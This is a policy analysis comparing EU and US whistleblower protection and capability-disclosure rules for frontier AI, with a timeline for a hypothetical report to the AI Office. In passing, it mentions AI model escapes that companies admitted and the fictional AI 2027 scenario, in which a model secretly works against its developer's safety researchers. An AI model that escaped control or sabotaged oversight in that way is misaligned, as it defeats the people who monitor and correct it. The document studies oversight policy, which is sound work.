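The Commission has disclosed little so far. It didn't name any recipient until seven weeks after the first requests. Lawmakers don't necessarily learn more. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in at Hugging Face, but Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

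The company may see more of the case than the public does. In proceedings that could end in a fine, it can read the Commission's file, except for protected confidential information, and respond to the preliminary findings. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for stronger protection for third parties who give information to the Commission. Its comments concerned draft rules for AI systems, not models, but the danger is similar for models because a company that reads how a case began may be able to work out who started it.

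The whistleblower learns less. The Directive defines feedback as information about the action that an authority has taken or plans to take, and its reasons. The AI Office could meet that definition by writing that it had questioned the company and found no breach. It wouldn't have to show the whistleblower the company's answers or say whether they confirmed the test score. The whistleblower could make the score public only under the Directive's strict conditions.

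The AI Office might also share a report with the experts on the Scientific Panel, which would give the report a second way to lead to action. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, Article 90 lets it send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, after informing the AI Board. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs from a company.

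The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

An alert goes to the AI Office, not to the public, and all the experts have signed a declaration of confidentiality. An insider who knows one of them would take a risk by sending a private message instead of using the tool. The experts serve in a personal capacity and most work at universities, so a court might not accept that writing to one of them counts as reporting to an authority.

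### A report filed on 4 January 2027

In this example, an engineer uses the tool on Monday 4 January 2027 to report that a new internal model is far better at hacking than anything the company sells, and that nobody has done the required risk assessment. The table gives the date for each of the AI Office's promises, counting Monday to Friday as working days.

The table also shows how often the company might release a new flagship model in the meantime. By mid-July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship. Eight weeks later, ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra. The table therefore assumes a new flagship every eight weeks, starting from the day of the report. This interval is a rough estimate based on one company, and the next could easily be twice as long.

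| Date | Days since the report | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 13 January | 9 | Deadline to confirm receipt |
| Friday 22 January | 18 | Deadline to say whether the AI Office can handle the case |
| Monday 1 March | 56 | First new flagship |
| Sunday 4 April | 90 | Deadline for feedback |
| Monday 26 April | 112 | Second new flagship |
| Monday 21 June | 168 | Third new flagship |
| Sunday 4 July | 181 | Deadline for feedback in an exceptional case |

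Both feedback deadlines fall on a Sunday, so the engineer might not hear back until the Monday. In the reply due on 22 January, the office only has to say whether the case is within its remit. It doesn't have to address the substance until the reply due in April, though officials may well ask the engineer questions before then.

If the company releases the model on 1 March and has signed the Code of Practice, it must send the AI Office a Model Report that day, or by 22 March if it qualifies for the extension of 15 business days. The office would then have an official account of the model's capabilities before it had to give the engineer any feedback. The engineer's report would have alerted the office eight to eleven weeks earlier, but this helps only if officials use the time, for instance to ask why the company has no risk assessment. If the company does not release the model, the requirement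 to send a Model Report at release will not apply, and the engineer's account could remain the only one the office has.

By April, the company could have used the model to help train its successor, so that officials end up asking about a system that staff have already replaced. It could also have belatedly done the risk assessment, announced the capability itself, or worked out who sent the report. Routine deletion of old logs might also have destroyed some of the evidence.

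A model that was attacking other companies would presumably get the AI Office's attention within days, but the office's first big case has not moved quickly. On 4 December 2026, 124 days after gaining its powers, the office was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about escapes that both companies had publicly admitted. At that pace, the engineer's case would reach the same stage on 8 May. Later cases may go faster because the Commission will have settled some legal questions and officials will have had practice. However, the engineer's company might deny everything, which could slow the case.

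## How the EU rules compare with what short-timeline advocates asked for

People who expect transformative AI by about 2030 have asked for protection for employees who warn about danger, which the EU now provides in part. Some also want companies to tell the public about a major new capability as soon as they find it, which no EU rule requires. Such a disclosure rule would do far more than employee protection to expose a hidden capability jump.

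### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies for four commitments. All thirteen signers had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and five still did. Six signed anonymously.

One of the signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had recently left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he risked nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

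The signers wanted companies to:

- stop banning criticism about risks, and stop using earned shares to punish it;
- offer a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

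As part of the last commitment, the signers accept that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they think staff should remain free to go to the public.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appeared in June 2024, two months before the AI Act came into force. It argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. It also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

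The letter does not forecast when transformative AI will arrive or call on companies to announce new capabilities. Its commitments concern risks, so they would have done little for an engineer who knew only about a startling mathematics score.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures

Four months later, Kokotajlo wrote an article for TIME with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024) sets out proposals they both supported. Companies would tell the public about major new capabilities. They would also publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and their reasons for thinking that their models won't cause a catastrophe. Employees would have whistleblower protection.

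Under the first measure, a company would tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the company's own safety plan. It would disclose only that the model has the capability, not how the company achieved it. The notice could go through the US government's AI Safety Institute, which could withhold the company's name.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the AI Office may not see such a result until the company releases the model, and the public may never see it.

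Both the measure and the Code let each company write its own thresholds, which is a weakness. A company whose models are near a threshold, as METR thought Anthropic's were in July 2026, could sincerely decide that it had nothing to announce. Safety plans also track dangers such as weapons and hacking, so a company could keep a great advance in mathematics to itself. That fits poorly with the proposal's aim of informing people about beneficial capabilities as well as harmful ones.

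For the fourth measure, Ball and Kokotajlo started from the final version of SB 1047. They thought its protections for employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks were "reasonably close to the ideal". These protections would have covered an employee who reported an extreme risk even if no law had been broken. LawAI lists Ball among the libertarian-minded commentators who reacted favourably to the whistleblower clauses of SB 53, SB 1047's successor.

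The article's argument doesn't depend on short timelines. It expresses deep uncertainty, noting that forecasts for the next decade range from something like the invention of word processing to machines more capable than people. But it warns that a company could build a system of "world-changing capability" more or less in secret.

### The leak in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes how such a secret might come out. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an internal model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. The company's safety researchers find signs that the model is working against them and circulate a memo.

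In the fictional scenario AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the New York Times in October 2027, and the public hears about the AI system Agent-4 for the first time. The newspaper also reports test results on biological weapons, persuasion and the automation of most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a joint committee with Agent-4's developer to oversee the company. America's allies are furious to learn that they had seen only glimpses of obsolete models.

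The scenario states that neither of its two endings is a recommendation, so the leak is a guess about how people would find out if nobody had to tell them, not a policy proposal.

European law would protect only part of this leak, even if the leaker worked in Dublin under an Irish contract. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that OpenBrain had broken the AI Act, which may not cover a model that has never left the company. If the Act does cover it, running the model without a proper risk assessment when it seems to be sabotaging safety work could well be a breach that poses an imminent danger, and the memo would be the evidence. But she wouldn't need the results on white-collar jobs to reveal that breach, so disclosing them would probably fail the Directive's necessity test and go unprotected, even though they might be the biggest news in the story for most of the newspaper's readers.

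A confidential report would be too slow for this scenario. If the leaker had written to the AI Office on 1 October 2027 instead, the office would have had until 1 January 2028 to give feedback. In the scenario's worse ending, AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027.

### What Congress and the think tanks have proposed since

The main American proposal for protecting AI whistleblowers is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of these:

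- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and go to federal court if there were no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages.

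The bill has not advanced far. Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists its introduction as the latest action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of a vote, but it was still a proposal when they wrote in August.

Two broader bills treat whistleblowers differently. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section against retaliation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let any member of the public send confidential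 incident reports to the government. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it contains no whistleblower protection, so an employee could be fired for using the channel.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published a report in August 2026 on the automation of AI research. IFP wants companies to publish much of what an insider might otherwise leak, including how their internal models compare with their public ones on every measure. It also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers. But it explicitly opposes a legal duty to publish the capability figures, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to information about managing risk.

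IFP is not committed to short timelines either. It reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and that a simple METR model projects more than 99% of research tasks will be automated in 2032. IFP considers rapid progress plausible and its effects poorly understood, and it chooses policies that would be useful even if the forecasts are wrong.

Of these proposals, only Kokotajlo's are clearly connected to short timelines. Senators, lawyers and IFP would have much the same case for protecting whistleblowers if transformative AI were twenty years away, and short timelines mainly strengthen the case for acting quickly.

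### Point by point

| | EU rules | "Right to Warn" letter | Ball and Kokotajlo | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers protection | A suspected breach of EU law | A concern about risk | A violation of law or an extreme risk | A violation of federal law, a poor response to a serious danger, or weak security |
| Who may receive a report | The company, a national authority or the AI Office | The board, regulators, an independent organisation or the public | Not specified | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
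| Non-disclosure agreements | Can't block a protected report | Companies stop banning criticism about risks | Not specified | Can't remove the employee's rights |
| Going public | Protected under strict conditions | Protected if other processes fail or don't exist | Not specified | Not protected |
| Staff location | Mainly people whose jobs come under EU employment law | Anywhere, if the company agrees | Not specified | Mainly the United States |
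| Capability disclosure | Partly, to the AI Office | Not requested | Promptly, to the public | Not required |

Ball and Kokotajlo left several cells blank because they referred readers to SB 1047 for the details.

The main dispute, shown in the first row, is over whether employees should be protected only if they report a breach of the law. In LawAI's example of why this requirement might be too strict, a company releases a model even though its tests show that the model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help with biological weapons. Under California's general whistleblower law, an employee who told the government would have no protection unless the release was illegal. Sayidali and colleagues similarly argue that an employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body might have had no protection.

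LawAI's example is much less troubling in Europe, because Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate that kind of risk, and the release would very likely be a breach. The signers of the 2024 letter were right that the law did not yet cover the risks they feared, but the AI Act has since created legal duties to address many of them. The requirement that a report concern a breach is still a problem where the Act's reach is uncertain, especially for models that a company does not release.

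The American bill is also closer to the EU's approach than it first appears. Besides a danger, it requires the employee to reasonably believe that the company has failed to respond appropriately, which is similar to believing that a provider has failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words about the company's response. They argue that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, makes the employee establish two things instead of one, and lets the company defend itself by pointing to any token measure.

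Without those words, the test would be whether there is a "substantial and specific danger". That standard has protected federal employees for decades, and Illinois has a similar rule for all workers. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required an impending catastrophe. Even so, the word "specific" would be a problem for someone reporting that a secret model has doubled the speed of a company's research. A judge would want to know who might be harmed and how, and that may depend on what the company builds next.

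The bill's security provision might work better for exposing a hidden model. It covers lapses that could let someone steal AI that matches or exceeds the state of the art, so an employee who reports that a secret model is on a badly protected server has to explain how good the model is to show that the lapse is covered. Under the EU rules on trade secrets, the same employee would have to show why officials needed the model's test score to understand the security failure. She might manage it, since better models need better security, but the connection between the score and the failure is less direct.

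The letter's signers wanted staff to be able to take concerns to the company's board, a regulator and an independent organisation. The EU's whistleblower tool gives staff an anonymous route to a regulator but not to the board, and an employee who consults an independent organisation about confidential details may be making a public disclosure under European law. The signers accepted that staff should use official processes first only if all three routes existed, so the tool alone wouldn't meet their condition.

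The American bill would let staff report to any member of Congress, which European law would probably also treat as public disclosure. It would also protect reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", without specifying that the agency must be American. An engineer in San Francisco could argue that this includes the AI Office. That argument would be risky, because Gitau and colleagues think Congress needs to expressly add even state regulators to the list.

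The bill creates no dedicated office to receive reports, although LawAI recommends one. The EU has both an office and legal protection for whistleblowers, but many of the people best placed to report can't rely on that protection.

Neither the EU rules nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act lets a company enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a protected report. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, cites the chilling effect of restrictive agreements as a reason for the bill. Gitau and colleagues object that the bill helps only people who know their rights and are willing to test them, since an employee who believes the agreement is binding will stay silent. They propose making it illegal to discourage reports, as a Securities and Exchange Commission rule already does for reports about securities. The Directive goes further than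 the bill here, because it requires penalties for companies that hinder reporting.

The EU also gives more protection to whistleblowers who go public. The American bill does not address public disclosure, and Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that protecting it would be unprecedented in the United States. The conditions they propose for protection closely resemble the Directive's: an earlier report that led to no adequate action, an imminent and serious danger, or good reason to expect retaliation, concealment or futility.

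The American bill has the advantage of location, because most people who see frontier models first work in California. The bill might still not reassure them. According to Gitau and colleagues, the median engineer at Anthropic reports total pay of about $557,000 a year, and shares make up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay. It is unsettled whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee has not yet earned. Some employees are in the US on visas that depend on their employer, and the bill doesn't mention immigration status. If they lose their jobs, they may have to leave the country before the Labor Department finishes its investigation.

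### The case against protecting more disclosures

LawAI supports stronger protection but also explains how it could go too far. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a competitor's employee to obtain that competitor's model weights and research methods. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. A law that protected publication could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce a dangerous capability.

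LawAI answers the objection by proposing to protect reports only if they go to a designated government office that can handle secrets. The EU's arrangement works roughly this way in practice. It deals well with the danger of theft, because an official in Brussels has no use for a training method and must keep it confidential, but it does so by keeping the public uninformed.

Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, a company would tell the public about a capability but keep the method secret. For example, it could announce that a model can now find and exploit serious software flaws on its own, without revealing how to build such a model. Defenders could start preparing, and the company would keep its lead.

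The separation isn't perfect, because just learning that something is possible can help rivals. If a company revealed that it had matched the world's best models with a tenth of the computing power, its rivals would know that a better training method exists and would look for it. IFP thinks such concerns are manageable, because leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most general technical trends. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, but the most surprising capability jumps are also the ones outsiders would most want to hear about.

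Keeping the company anonymous would help a little, since a thief would have less to go on than if the company had announced its notice. But Ball and Kokotajlo named only four companies at the frontier in 2024, so rivals could often guess which one had filed.

False alarms are harder to deal with. Many of the insiders AIWI surveyed doubted their own ability to recognise a serious risk, and people who are unsure may report a harmless finding as well as miss a dangerous one. *AI 2027* itself shows how a warning can become stronger as it passes from researchers to the press. The researchers' evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and their detection methods produce false positives, but the newspaper headline is "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The fear turns out to be justified in the scenario, but in another case the same evidence could lead to the same headline when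 the fear is unfounded.

IFP worries that a political backlash against AI could produce badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Ball and Kokotajlo also fear that a misinformed public could pass "clueless laws". In both proposals, better public information is part of the remedy. Leaks are most likely to mislead when they are the only source of news. A routine notice based on a defined test would probably cause less panic than a leaked memo, and outside experts could question it more easily.

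One reason to send uncertain warnings to officials first, as the EU does, is that an expert at the AI Office can ask for the underlying data before anyone raises an alarm. This causes a delay, which someone who expects AI to run out of control within months may reasonably think is too long.

### Why capability news needs a duty to disclose

Whistleblower protection mostly helps enforce other rules. It lets employees safely report a company that breaks a legal duty, but when the company has no such duty, an employee who reveals its secret is usually just breaking a confidence. How much whistleblowers can reveal about AI capabilities therefore depends heavily on whether companies have a duty to disclose those capabilities.

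Suppose an employee in Dublin knows that her company's secret model is far more capable than anything the public has seen. The table shows what she could report with protection under four possible sets of rules.

| | Protection for breaches only | Protection for serious risks too |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose capabilities | Nothing, unless the company broke some other rule | The capability, if it is dangerous |
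| Duty to disclose major capabilities | Any major capability the company kept quiet about | The same, plus dangers that the duty doesn't cover |

EU rules mostly protect employees who report breaches of the law. They require companies to disclose some information to the AI Office, but not to give general notice when they discover a capability. The signers of the 2024 letter and the American senators want protection to cover reports of danger as well. That would help an employee who wanted to report that a model could make weapons or escape, but it would do little if the model was simply much better at research. Requiring companies to report by a deadline when a model passes a capability threshold would help her in both cases, because she would only have to show that the model had passed the threshold and the company had missed the deadline. She wouldn't need to persuade a judge that AI research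 is dangerous.

Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure, a duty to announce capabilities, would do more for public knowledge of AI progress than their fourth, whistleblower protection. The fourth would also become more useful if the first were law. They don't make this argument themselves, and they present the measures as useful separately. Whistleblower protection is clearly useful on its own, since it can stop a dangerous release or expose a false safety claim.

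Some newer proposals separate whistleblower protection from mandatory disclosure. If Congress followed IFP's advice, companies would publish capability figures voluntarily, and employees would be protected when they reported violations and dangers. An employee whose company quietly stopped publishing the figures would have nothing to report, because the company would have broken no law. Gitau and colleagues rely even more on insiders, and suggest that protected public disclosure could be an alternative to burdensome rules on risk management. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) objects to lawmakers empowering whistleblowers rather than regulating the technology. The objection seems right for capability news, since insiders can't easily replace a rule even though they can enforce one.

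The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from June 2026, comes closest to combining the two. It would have the government set capability thresholds and require companies to report certain incidents, even for models they use only internally. IFP quotes a clause covering an internal model with a demonstrated ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. If Congress passed both this bill and Grassley's, federal law would protect an employee who reported that her company had concealed such a model. The government would learn about the model, though the public still might not.

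The clause applies only if the model has shown this ability "when unprompted", but researchers normally tell a model what to work on. A company could argue that its model never met the definition because it doubled the pace of research only when staff kept asking it to. An employee would then again have to argue that a very large capability jump was also a breach.

Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, a company has to announce a capability when it first observes it, so a company could avoid the announcement by not running the test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already prohibits this for the models it covers by requiring providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. An employee who knew that managers had cancelled a test to avoid learning the result could report it to the AI Office today.
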